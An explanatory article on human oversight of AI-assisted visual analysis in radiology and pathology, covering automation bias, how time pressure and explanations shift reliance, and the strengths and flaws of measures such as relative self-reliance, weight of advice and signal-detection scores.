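# Human oversight of AI-assisted visual analysis: how time pressure and explanations change reliance

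## What people do when they analyse images with AI

In AI-assisted visual analysis, a person examines an image while also seeing a computer program's output about it. A radiologist studies a chest X-ray on which software has drawn a box around a possible tumour. A pathologist estimates how much of the tissue on a microscope slide is cancerous while seeing a percentage computed by software. Other programs mark objects in baggage X-rays and aerial photographs. The person gives the final answer, and employers and regulators count on that person to catch the program's mistakes, a duty known as human oversight.

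Many of the controlled studies come from medicine, where the software is already common. Elnaeem (2026) reports in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* that the US Food and Drug Administration's public list of AI-enabled medical devices passed 1,400 entries by the end of 2025, and that radiology was the largest specialty. The European Union's AI Act classifies most AI in medical devices as high-risk and requires human oversight of it.

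### The steps of a reading

A radiologist looking at the chest X-ray of a 68-year-old smoker has to decide whether the patient needs a CT scan to follow up a possible lung tumour. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) gave radiologists this task and showed the AI's output as the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" in the corner of the image.

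Readers start by searching the image. A chest X-ray flattens the chest into two dimensions, so ribs, heart and vessels overlap and can hide a small nodule. Readers do not inspect every part of the film. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025) tracked the gaze of three radiologists in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*. On films with a nodule and no AI output, each reader's gaze typically crossed between 47% and 68% of the lung area, in 4 to 10 seconds.

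After finding a pale spot, the radiologist must judge whether it is a nodule, a nipple shadow or two ribs crossing. Search and judgement can fail separately, because a reader may never look at the tumour, or may look straight at it and call it harmless. In an experiment reported in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, a misplaced AI mark made people more likely to mistake a cancer they had found for a benign mass.

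Then the radiologist compares the AI output with the image by going back to the marked place or, if there is no mark, asking whether an earlier suspicion still holds. Finally, the radiologist decides whether to order the CT scan. This is a separate step because people can judge an image correctly and still act on the AI output. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports this in breast imaging. When trainee radiologists saw a wrong AI risk estimate but put the image in the right diagnostic category, they still changed the patient's management to fit the estimate in 19.4% of cases.

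Readers can skip any of these steps. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, describe several ways in which this leads to a missed target. A reader who expects the software to mark anything important may end the search early. A reader looking at a borderline spot may wait for a mark, and so require stronger evidence than usual before calling it suspicious. A reader may also dismiss a suspicion because no mark appeared, even though the designers meant the marks only to draw attention, never to clear a patient. False marks take time to dismiss, which leaves less time for the search. Alberdi and colleagues object to calling these behaviours "complacency". In their own study of breast screening, some of these effects occurred among readers who said they distrusted the tool.

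### What the AI shows, and when

An AI output can be a bare label such as "Abnormal", a confidence score, a box around a region, or an estimate, such as the size of a fetus or a patient's risk of cancer. Newer systems write their findings as text. The form of the output affects how much work is left for the reader, who has to search the whole film if given only a label but can start by judging the marked region if given a box. Elnaeem warns that a wrong measurement is dangerous because it looks plausible, so the reader has to check where on the image the software measured.

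Written findings cover more of the task than a label does, so users have less need to look at the image again. Radiologists who tried the system in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) said that with only a label, they still had to go back to the film to locate and describe the finding. With written findings, they finished reports on abnormal films in about 2.5 minutes, compared with 5.5 minutes without them. The difference combines time saved on writing with any time saved on looking at the film.

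The way AI output is presented can sway people even when the underlying information hardly changes. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists check X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings each. The AI output was a confidence score, plus a red triangle whenever the score reached 60%. Readers who had the output from the start reported 20% of the findings that scored just under the threshold and 48% of those just over it. Among readers who gave a provisional answer before seeing the output, the increase was smaller, from 25% to 40%. These readers almost never revised an answer, so the X-rays themselves probably explain their increase, and the triangle explains the extra increase in the other group.

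Those two groups represent the two usual arrangements, concurrent reading and second-reader use. In concurrent reading, the AI output is on the screen from the start. In second-reader use, the person reads the image alone before the output appears. If the person must also record an answer before seeing the output, the procedure is called judgement-first. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024) lists further modes, including triage, in which software sorts the queue.

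Neither arrangement was clearly better in the veterinary study. On the findings with the most dependable correct answers, concurrent readers were right 96% of the time when the AI was right and 62% when it was wrong, compared with 94% and 66% for the judgement-first group. These gaps are small, and the study had too few readers to establish whether accuracy differed. The judgement-first readers' revisions are more informative. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. They took no longer over the task than the concurrent readers.

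### Reliance, trust and understanding

Reliance is a behaviour, the extent to which a person's final answer follows the AI output. Overreliance is following the output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means telling right outputs from wrong ones and following only the right ones, which is harder than simply following the AI more often or less often. Researchers have several formulas for measuring it.

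Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. A radiologist with forty films waiting may accept a box the software has drawn even though she doubts it, and one who thinks highly of the software may have no time to open it. Fear of blame can also affect reliance. In a study by Bernstein and colleagues, radiologists followed false "Abnormal" labels somewhat more often when they believed the label would stay in the patient's file.

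Understanding is what a person knows about the image and about the AI. Demonstrated understanding is measured by performance, such as how well people predict where the AI will fail, while perceived understanding is how well people say they understand. Neither can be inferred from whether a person relies on the AI. A radiologist can accept a correct box without knowing why the software drew it, and can know that the software confuses nipples with nodules yet still accept the next nipple it marks as a nodule.

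Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output instead of checking for oneself. Anchoring is the tendency of a number or answer already seen to pull later judgements towards it, whether it came from a machine or a colleague. A radiologist who sees the AI output "Abnormal" and then carefully searches the whole film has avoided automation bias, but may still have been anchored by the output.

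### Omission and commission

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the person misses something because the AI did not flag it, as when a radiologist sends a smoker home because the software did not mark the tumour on his chest X-ray. In an error of commission, the person accepts a false flag without checking it, or despite contrary evidence, as when a radiologist orders a needless CT scan because the software flagged a nipple shadow as a possible tumour.

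The distinction comes from research on aviation. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce 6 events out of 100. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, although they could have checked it against gauges they knew to be accurate. Yet the aided group did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84. These students guessed that the aid's instructions were correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so excessive faith in it does not explain their errors.

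Two standard measures describe how often a detector is right. Sensitivity is the share of images with a target that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of images without a target that it leaves alone. Matsumoto and colleagues placed the boxes on their 180 chest X-rays by hand so that both came to 80%:

| | AI output right | AI output wrong | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 films with a nodule | 96 nodules boxed | 24 nodules unmarked | Sensitivity 96/120 = 80% |
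| 60 films without a nodule | 48 films unmarked | 12 films with a false box | Specificity 48/60 = 80% |

With AI, one of the three radiologists missed more of the nodules it left unmarked (errors of omission) and misread more of the healthy films on which it drew a false box (errors of commission). Of 12 films with a nodule but no boxes, this radiologist read 8 correctly without AI and 2 with it. Of the 12 healthy films with a false box, the number read correctly fell from 7 to 2. The other two radiologists lost little accuracy on the false boxes and did slightly better on the unmarked nodules, so an average across the three would not have described any of them.

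### Why the few wrong outputs matter most

A radiologist who checks an AI's reading improves the result only when the AI is wrong and the radiologist catches the error. In the simple model in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), the AI errs with probability *p*, and a person who spends effort *e* on checking catches an error with probability *q(e)*, so the chance of a wrong final answer is *p* × (1 − *q(e)*). If the person catches half the errors, checking prevents one wrong answer in every 20 images when the AI errs on 10% of them, but only one in every 200 when it errs on 1%, for the same effort per image. The paper proves that if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of getting people to put any effort into checking grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The model leaves out cases where real readers overrule an AI that was right.

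The important errors become even rarer when the disease is rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of images with a target well below 1% in cancer screening and airport baggage checks. If the share were 1%, an AI with 80% sensitivity and specificity would leave 20 tumours unmarked in 10,000 films and put false boxes on 1,980 healthy films. If both measures were 95%, it would leave 5 tumours unmarked, or one for every 2,000 films.

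People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, cites a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Those targets were objects in pictures, but *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes oversight as a detection task too, in which the overseer looks for cues that an output is wrong. People may therefore also miss a larger share of AI errors when those errors are rare.

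*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out the irony that developers build many of these systems to outperform human experts, who then have to oversee them. In *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?*, for example, three AI models detected between 62.5% and 77.3% of abnormalities on Japanese screening films that had raised a suspicion of lung cancer, while the first human readers detected 59.3%. Even the best model missed more than a fifth of the abnormalities, which someone else would still have to find.

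### How a controlled study is built

Rare errors are also hard to study, because showing a radiologist 12 unmarked tumours at a rate of one in 2,000 would require 24,000 films. Most studies, including the one by Bernstein and colleagues, therefore raise the error rate.

The participants were six radiologists at one site, who each read 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer. Other experiments use trainees or lay people. Kunar recruited students with no training in mammograms, who could work through 1,000 images in each condition, far more than specialists have time for. Researchers also need a reference standard, the answer they treat as correct. In the chest X-ray study, biopsies confirmed the cancers, and CT scans showed that the other patients had no nodule. Fogliato and colleagues had to rely on the majority vote of 10 to 13 radiologists, who often disagreed, so some of the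 "errors" in their study may have been sound readings.

The chest X-ray study used no AI. One of the researchers chose every output and included 12 deliberate errors, 4 false "Normal" labels and 8 false "Abnormal" ones. Planting errors lets the experimenter decide which images get wrong outputs, but the errors may be ones that no real product would make. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) used a real program's errors instead. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with a commercial program that had produced false findings on half of them.

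The conditions are the versions of the task that the experimenter compares. Bernstein's radiologists read the same films four times, at least a month apart: without AI, with an AI label they believed would stay in the patient's file, with a label they believed would not, and with a label plus a box around any suspicious region. Because the same people worked in every condition, differences in skill between them don't distort the comparison, but the order of the conditions can. The session without AI always came first and the one with boxes always last, so practice may account for some of the apparent benefit of the boxes.

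The most important measure for oversight is the error rate on images the AI got wrong, compared with the error rate on the same images without AI. On the four cancers with a false "Normal" label, the radiologists failed to ask for a CT scan 2.7% of the time without AI and 33.0% of the time when the label was to stay on file. On the eight healthy films with a false "Abnormal" label, needless requests rose from 51.4% to 86.0%. The researchers excluded one radiologist who had realised the cover story was false, so the figures for missed cancers come from five people reading four films, or twenty readings in each condition. They are good evidence that a wrong label can turn a correct reading into a wrong one, but not of how often that happens in a hospital, where wrong outputs may be much rarer and a missed tumour has consequences for the patient and the doctor.

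## Measuring how much people rely on the AI

Bernstein and colleagues measured the effect of wrong labels by comparing radiologists' error rates on the same films with and without AI. This kind of comparison shows only the net effect. If the AI leads someone to change ten wrong answers to right ones and ten right answers to wrong ones, the error rate stays the same, although the person followed the AI twenty times. To count the two kinds of change separately, researchers usually ask for two answers to each image, one before the AI output appears and one after.

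In an invented set of 100 images, each image comes with a yes/no question, such as whether a tumour is present. The AI is right on 80 of them and the person's first answer is right on 70. Both are right on 56 images, only the AI on 24, only the person on 14, and neither on 6. The AI therefore contradicts the person's first answer on 38 images (24 + 14). We assume the person never changes an answer the AI agrees with.

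The person works through the set without hurry and, on the 24 images where only the AI is right, switches to its answer 12 times. On the 14 where only the person is right, the person holds firm 10 times. Now suppose the same person, with the same first answers, has to hurry, and switches on 20 of the 24 but holds firm on only 5 of the 14. The common measures of reliance describe the two sessions as follows:

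| Measure | What it counts | Unhurried | Hurried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Final answers that are right | 78/100 = 78% | 81/100 = 81% |
| Agreement | Final answers that match the AI | 78/100 = 78% | 91/100 = 91% |
| Switching | Contradicted first answers changed to match the AI | 16/38 = 42% | 29/38 = 76% |
| Overreliance | Wrong AI outputs followed | 10/20 = 50% | 15/20 = 75% |
| Underreliance | Right AI outputs rejected | 12/80 = 15% | 4/80 = 5% |
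| Negative consultations | Right first answers lost to wrong AI outputs | 4/100 = 4% | 9/100 = 9% |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches where only the AI was right | 12/24 = 50% | 20/24 = 83% |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers kept where only the person was right | 10/14 = 71% | 5/14 = 36% |

### From agreement to the two-part measure

Agreement is the easiest of these measures to collect, because it requires neither a first answer nor a reference standard, but it is also the least informative about reliance. The unhurried person's final answers match the AI's on 78 images, but on 62 of those, the person's answer already matched before the AI output appeared. Two competent readers of the same X-ray will often agree without influencing each other. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) make the general point that nobody can infer reliance from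 a case where the first answer already matches the AI's advice.

Switching excludes those cases because it counts only the 38 images on which the AI contradicted the person, so it isolates the AI's influence. But it doesn't distinguish between a switch that corrects a missed tumour and one that abandons a correct reading.

Overreliance and underreliance rates use the reference standard to determine whether the AI's output was correct. They don't require an answer from the person before they see that output, so they suit concurrent reading. However, they can count errors the AI did not cause as overreliance. Six of the ten wrong outputs that the unhurried person "follows" are on images that the person had already got wrong alone.

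A count of negative consultations leaves out those six and keeps only the cases in which wrong advice replaced a correct first judgement. There are 4 in the unhurried session and 9 in the hurried one. The percentage depends on the denominator. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, divides by all judgements made with AI, which here gives 4% and 9%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines overreliance as the same count divided by only the cases of initial disagreement, which gives 11% and 24%. Dividing by the 14 images on which a negative consultation was possible gives 29% and 64%. Overreliance figures from different studies may therefore differ only because their denominators do.

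Counting negative consultations also requires a cutoff between right and wrong answers, which some tasks don't have. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a piece of tissue. The researchers set the cutoff at 25%, the share needed for direct DNA sequencing, and called an estimate correct if it fell on the same side as the reference standard. Under this rule, changing an estimate from 26% to 24% can count as a negative consultation, but changing it from a correct 60% to 30% cannot.

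In 2023 Schemmer and colleagues proposed a measure with two parts, which von Felten and colleagues and many others have since adopted. It uses only the images on which exactly one of the two, the person or the AI, was right at the start:

- Relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's correct answer ÷ images on which only the AI was right
- Relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept ÷ images on which only the person was right

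Someone who always knew whether to trust the AI or their own judgement would score 1 on both measures. Someone who accepts all of the AI's advice scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who ignores the AI scores the reverse. In the example, time pressure changes the scores from 0.50 and 0.71 to 0.83 and 0.36, so the person accepts more correct advice but also abandons more of their own correct judgements.

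Many studies combine the two components into one figure. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), researchers have reported the components separately, added them, taken their ratio or kept them as two dimensions. An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how a combined score can mislead. Adding written explanations to AI advice raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants caught no more of the AI's errors. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within what chance could produce.

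A practical weakness of the two-part measure is that relative self-reliance is calculated from few images. In the example, one image changes it by 7 percentage points. If the AI were right on 95 of the 100 images instead of 80, and its errors were unrelated to the person's, only three or four images could be used to calculate it.

The measure also requires people to answer before they see the AI's answer, which can change the behaviour under study. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that many real decisions don't include this independent first answer, and that people who give one may anchor on it. The veterinary radiologists who answered first in Fogliato and colleagues' study hardly ever changed their answers, but a hospital that shows its radiologists the AI output from the start should not assume that it will influence them as little.

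Collecting the first answers in a separate session, as Rosbach and colleagues did two weeks before the AI-assisted session, avoids this problem. But people who see an image twice sometimes give different answers even without AI. Some apparent negative consultations will reflect this inconsistency, and only a repeat session without AI would show how many.

### Accuracy can rise while error-catching falls

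The hurried person in the example scores 81 and the unhurried one 78. The hurried person switches to correct advice eight more times but gives up five more correct first answers, for a net gain of three. In the 14 cases where the person's first answer was right and the AI was wrong, the unhurried person keeps the right answer 10 times and the hurried one 5 times. An employer who tracked only accuracy would see an improvement, even though the human check meant to catch the AI's mistakes had become half as effective.

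Following the AI is the better bet because it is more accurate than the person. When they disagree, the AI is right on 24 of 38 images. A person who couldn't tell which to believe would do best to accept every output, and would score 80. The unhurried person overrules the AI 22 times and is wrong on 12 of them, so they score two points less than the AI working alone. Schoeffer and colleagues use the term complementarity for a result better than the AI would achieve alone. The hurried person achieves this by one point, but the unhurried person does not.

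Neither comes near 94, the score possible for someone who always chose correctly between their own first answer and the AI's. That person would miss only the six images that both got wrong at the start. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) recommends a benchmark of this general type, the performance a person would reach by optimally combining the information in their own predictions and the AI's. This is a fairer target than a perfect score because it requires only information that the person and the AI have between them.

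The three-point gain also depends on the AI staying as accurate as it is. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner and the AI, unused to its images, is right on only 60 in 100. If the person's accuracy is unchanged and their errors are unrelated to the AI's, only the AI is right on 18 images and only the person on 28. If the unhurried and hurried person each switch and hold firm at the same rates as before, the unhurried person now scores 71 and the hurried one 67. The hospital could have anticipated this from the fall in relative self-reliance, but not from accuracy measured under the old conditions.

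Schoeffer and colleagues give a starker hypothetical case. People working with an AI that is right 70% of the time follow half its recommendations, but can't tell correct ones from incorrect ones, so they get 50% of decisions right. Adding either of two explanations raises their accuracy to 60%, so accuracy alone can't be used to distinguish the explanations, even though they affect reliance very differently. With one, people follow only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct, and override every error the AI makes. With the other, they follow 90% and override only correct recommendations, so they catch none of the AI's errors.

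Nor does a fall in caught errors prove that a person has become worse at spotting them. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, treat the response to advice as a problem in signal detection, the theory of how people tell a signal from noise. They separate the ability to distinguish right advice from wrong, written *d′*, from the general readiness to accept advice of either kind, written *c*. Let *H* be the rate at which people take correct advice that contradicts them, and *F* the rate at which they take incorrect advice that contradicts them. Then

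*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. *H* is the same as relative AI reliance, and *F* is one minus relative self-reliance. A *d′* of zero means that a person accepts good and bad advice equally often. A positive *c* means a tendency to reject advice and a negative *c* a tendency to accept it.

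*d′* is 0.57 for the unhurried person and 0.60 for the hurried one, while *c* is 0.28 and −0.67 respectively. The hurried person can tell right advice from wrong about as well, but is more willing to accept it. Training people to recognise the AI's typical mistakes is a sensible response to a low *d′*, but it may do little for a reader who can already recognise them and accepts the output anyway because the queue is long.

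The same model gives the final accuracy. If *p* is the share of first answers that are right and *a* the share of AI outputs that are right, and if the two make unrelated errors, then

accuracy = *pa* + *p*(1 − *a*)(1 − *F*) + (1 − *p*)*aH*

The terms are the proportions of images on which both were right, the person rightly kept their own answer, and the person rightly switched to the AI's. For the unhurried session, they add up to 0.56 + 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.78. In practice, people and AI often fail on the same difficult images, and observed counts must then replace the products in the formula.

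Real people tend to be more stubborn than the person in the example. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements, four of them from medicine (skin lesions and colonoscopy) and the others on tasks such as spotting faked videos and predicting rearrest. People adopted correct AI advice in 34% of the cases where it contradicted their own answer, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of the cases where the AI's advice was wrong. These averages give a *d′* of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to take either. Underreliance reduced their accuracy more than overreliance did, because the AI was right 77% of the time. An average across ten datasets can't predict how people will behave in a particular reading room, but it is a reason to measure both underreliance and overreliance, even where people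 fear only overreliance.

### Estimates on a scale

A pathologist who estimates that 40% of the cells on a slide are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 70%, and settles on 50% has neither accepted nor rejected the output. For judgements like this, researchers use the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the AI's that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

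If a person first estimates 40, the AI suggests 70 and the person settles on 50, the measure is (50 − 40) / (70 − 40), or one third. A value of 0 means the person did not move, and 1 means the person adopted the AI's figure. Rosbach and colleagues, who applied the measure to pathologists with and without time limits, cite earlier research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study in which general practitioners estimating cancer risk moved 54% of the way. They note that moving halfway would generally be rational if the advice is honest and independent of the person's own estimate.

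The formula fails in several ways. It is undefined when the first estimate equals the AI's, because the denominator is zero. When the two estimates are close, a small adjustment can produce a large value. For example, a pathologist who starts at 49%, sees an AI estimate of 50% and ends at 52% has a weight of advice of 3. The value is negative when people move away from the advice, so a pathologist who starts at 40%, sees an AI estimate of 70% and drops to 10% scores −1.

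Researchers often clip such values to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping keeps a few extreme cases from dominating the average, but it gives a pathologist who moved away from the AI's estimate the same score as one who ignored it. Rosbach and colleagues warn that clipping may hide the true size of the anchoring effect.

A normalised version keeps every result between 0 and 1 by using absolute distances, which have no sign:

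normalised weight = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The drawback is that the score doesn't show whether a person moved toward the AI's estimate or away from it. If a pathologist's first estimate is 40% and the AI's is 70%, a final estimate of 50% scores 10 / (20 + 10), or one third. A final estimate of 10%, which is further from the AI's, scores 30 / (60 + 30), which is also one third. The score also doesn't show overshooting, since final estimates of 60% and 100% both score two thirds. When the first estimate equals the AI's, any change scores one half, although there was no distance to cover. The formula is still undefined when all three estimates are identical, and Rosbach and colleagues excluded those cases.

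Regression avoids the division. Solving the original formula for the final estimate gives

final = (1 − *w*) × first + *w* × advice

and a statistical model can then find the weights that best fit all the judgements together. Cases in which the person and the AI started from the same number no longer cause a failure, though they carry no information about the weights either. Trouble comes when the two sets of estimates rise and fall together, as they will if both the pathologist and the AI are any good at reading the same slides. The model then has difficulty deciding which of the two pulled the final estimate up.

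None of these versions shows whether moving toward the AI's estimate made a person more accurate. A weight of 1 means the person adopted the AI's estimate completely, which gives an accurate answer when the AI is right and a large error when it is far off. Rosbach and colleagues therefore also measured how far each estimate lay from the reference standard.

### What studies choose to count

Researchers have introduced measures of reliance faster than they have agreed on them. Raees and Papangelis searched two databases for experiments published since 2018 that used behaviour to measure appropriate reliance, and kept 22 of 729 results. They found three views of what appropriate reliance is.

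Ten of the studies took what the review calls the traditional view, that people should end up following correct AI outputs and rejecting incorrect ones, whatever they thought beforehand. Another ten took Schemmer and colleagues' appropriateness view, which concerns what people do when their initial answer is right and the AI's is wrong, or the reverse. The remaining two took the dominance view, which concerns whether the AI's influence on a decision was beneficial or harmful.

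Some cases are classified differently under the three views. In the example, the six images that the person and the AI both got wrong count as six instances of overreliance under the traditional view, are excluded under the appropriateness view, and count as detrimental reliance under the dominance view. When a person abandons a wrong first answer for the AI's correct one, the dominance view's term is "beneficial over-reliance", because the person deferred to the AI and gained by it, whereas overreliance is by definition an error under the other two views.

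Accuracy was the most common measure, reported in 16 of the 22 studies. Thirteen reported overreliance, but only eight reported underreliance. A study that measures only overreliance can make almost any deterrent look successful. If a warning led the person in the example to ignore the AI altogether, negative consultations would fall to zero, but accuracy would fall to 70.

Twenty of the 22 studies behind these measures used novices, and seven simulated the AI. The measures also assume a single answer that is either right or wrong. Raees and Papangelis note that this fits poorly with generative AI, whose output often has no fixed correct version. For example, an AI-written X-ray report that describes four findings correctly and invents a fifth is only partly right, and a radiologist who signs it after deleting a sentence has followed only part of it.

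Every measure so far is also based only on answers, which don't show how much work went into them. A radiologist who searches the whole film and then accepts the AI's "Normal" gives the same answer as one who only glances at the label. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) try to measure this work in computer programming. They record a programmer's screen and keystrokes, divide the session into *n* steps, and use a language model to estimate *m*, the number of steps an average person would have needed without AI. The score is (*m* − *n*)/*m*, the share of steps saved.

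Forty programmers built web applications with AI tools, half with a one-hour limit and half with a four-hour limit. The average score was 0.451 under the short limit and 0.308 under the long one, a statistically significant difference. Programmers also kept a larger share of AI-written code under the short limit (0.152 against 0.052), but this difference was not significant. Padmakumar and colleagues treated it as established that time pressure increases reliance and used the experiment to check their measure, so the result should not also count as strong evidence for the effect of time pressure. An equivalent measure for images would have to estimate how much looking a reader skipped, perhaps from the kind of eye tracking that Matsumoto and colleagues used on chest X-rays.

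### When the reference standard is wrong

All the measures except agreement, switching, the weight of advice and the offloading score depend on knowing when the AI was right. If the reference standard is wrong about an image with a yes/no answer, both the reader's answer and the AI's are scored incorrectly. A reader who was right to defer to the AI is then counted as overrelying, and one who was wrong to defer is credited with good judgement.

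A few wrong labels in the reference standard can greatly distort the results. The hurried person's accuracy appeared to rise from 70 to 81 with AI. But if the reference standard is wrong on 4 of the 24 images where only the AI seemed to be right, and the person switched to the AI's answer on all four, then the person's first answers on those images were correct. The true accuracy is then 74 before the AI output and 77 after it, so the apparent gain of 11 points shrinks to 3, and the number of negative consultations rises from 9 to 13.

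As the AI gets more accurate, label errors make up a larger share of its apparent mistakes. If the AI is wrong on 5% of images and the labels are wrong on a different 5%, about half of the AI's apparent mistakes are label errors. A researcher studying how people respond to those apparent mistakes would be studying responses to correct advice about half the time.

In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) tested how much this matters by scoring the same decisions twice. Fifty-one Hungarian secondary-school students with no medical training judged whether each of 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, once with AI and once without, 28 days apart and in random order. In the AI session, they recorded a diagnosis before they saw the AI's answer, its confidence and a heatmap. The researchers had chosen the images so that the AI was right on only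 35 of the 50, according to the labels in the public collection the X-rays came from.

When scored against the original labels, the students were right 60.4% of the time without the AI and 65.3% with it, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.002). A radiologist and two trainee radiologists then regraded the images without seeing those labels. Knee osteoarthritis is graded from 0 to 4, and they gave 23 of the 50 images a grade of 1, which means a doubtful case between healthy and diseased. On the other 27 images, accuracy was 78.4% without the AI and 80.8% with it, and the difference was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.178).

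Most of the change came from dropping the 23 doubtful images, so it does not by itself show that bad labels created the benefit. The remaining 27 images also showed no significant gain when scored with their original labels. The students' improvement had been concentrated on the doubtful images, where the AI steered them towards the answer in the public collection. A more direct test of relabelling keeps all 50 images and counts the doubtful ones as either all healthy or all diseased. The gain was not significant in either case.

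The AI may still have provided some benefit. When Baltay and colleagues compared each student's answers immediately before and after the AI output on the 27 clearer images, 61 answers changed from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong, a small net gain that just reached significance (*p* = 0.046). There is also little reason to treat the panel's labels as the truth, because its members' independent grades agreed only slightly better than chance and they tended to grade higher than the original readers had. The two sets of expert labels lead to different conclusions, and the experiment does not establish which set is better.

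The reliance figures changed even more than the accuracy figures. Under the original labels, students followed a wrong AI output in 15.6% of all their decisions. This fell to 11.4% when only the 27 clearer images were counted, and to 7.8% with the panel's grades. The panel's grades changed the labels of only five of those images, all from healthy to diseased. The AI had classified three of them as diseased, so 101 decisions to agree with it changed from overreliance to appropriate reliance. It had classified the other two as healthy, so 51 decisions to agree with it changed from appropriate reliance to overreliance.

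The kind of error that students seemed prone to accept also depended on the scoring. When the doubtful images were left out, every case of overreliance involved a student accepting the AI's failure to detect disease, because the AI had raised no false alarms on the clearer images. When the doubtful images were counted as healthy, students had accepted a false alarm in 247 of the 354 cases. A hospital would train its staff to look for disease the AI misses if it relied on the first scoring, and to question what the AI flags if it relied on the second, although both use the same students' answers to the same 50 X-rays.

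## Measuring whether people understand the AI and the image

Researchers have to test understanding directly, because reliance figures, such as those for the students who judged knee X-rays, do not show what people understood. They can ask people what the image contains, what rule the AI follows, and when the AI is likely to be wrong. A person can understand one of these without the others. A radiologist may read chest X-rays well and know nothing about the software. An engineer may know that a program labels an animal "wolf" whenever there is snow behind it, yet be unable to tell a wolf from a husky. A technician may have noticed that the software often fails on films from one scanner without knowing why.

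### A test for each kind of understanding

To test whether people understand an image, researchers ask them about it without showing the AI output and compare their answers with the reference standard. *Vibe Visualizing* (Lee, Ward and colleagues, 2026) mentions two ready-made questionnaires for charts, VLAT, which tests how well people read well-made charts, and CALVI, which tests whether they can reason about misleading ones. Neither covers working with an AI, where a person also has to describe the chart they want, judge the AI's analysis and ask for corrections.

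Researchers usually test whether people understand the AI's rule through forward simulation, in which people predict the AI's output on a new case. A prediction earns a point if it matches the AI's output, even if that output is wrong, as when someone correctly predicts that the AI will call a husky a wolf.

Counterfactual simulation tests people on altered cases, in one of two ways. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a version in which people see a case with its AI output and explanation, then predict the output after a change to the case. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) instead had people find a change to one attribute of the case that would change the AI's output. In forward simulation, people only have to state the AI's output for the original case.

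Their 340 participants did both tasks with data on wines and mushrooms, and were less accurate on the counterfactual one, which requires reasoning backwards from the desired output. Each case was a short table of six attributes, which are easy to alter. Counterfactual questions about X-rays are harder to test. For example, to find out whether the software would still mark a spot if the rib crossing it were absent, someone would have to edit the rib out of the image convincingly.

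Researchers test whether people know when an AI is likely to fail in two ways. In the first, they show people AI outputs, some of them wrong, and ask them to pick out the errors. Someone who is good at reading images can do this without knowing anything about the AI, so the result reflects understanding of both the image and the AI. In the second, they show people explanations from several AI models that give the same answers, and ask which model will be most accurate on new images.

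Perceived understanding is much easier to measure. People rate a statement such as "I understand how the model works" from 1 to 5, which requires no reference standard and no access to the AI.

### From ratings to performance

In 2020 many researchers evaluated explanations by such ratings or by proxy tasks, such as predicting the AI's output, which are simplified substitutes for the decision people will eventually make. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) warned against depending on either. Two large image studies published at the end of 2021 used performance instead of ratings as their main measure, but their tasks were still artificial.

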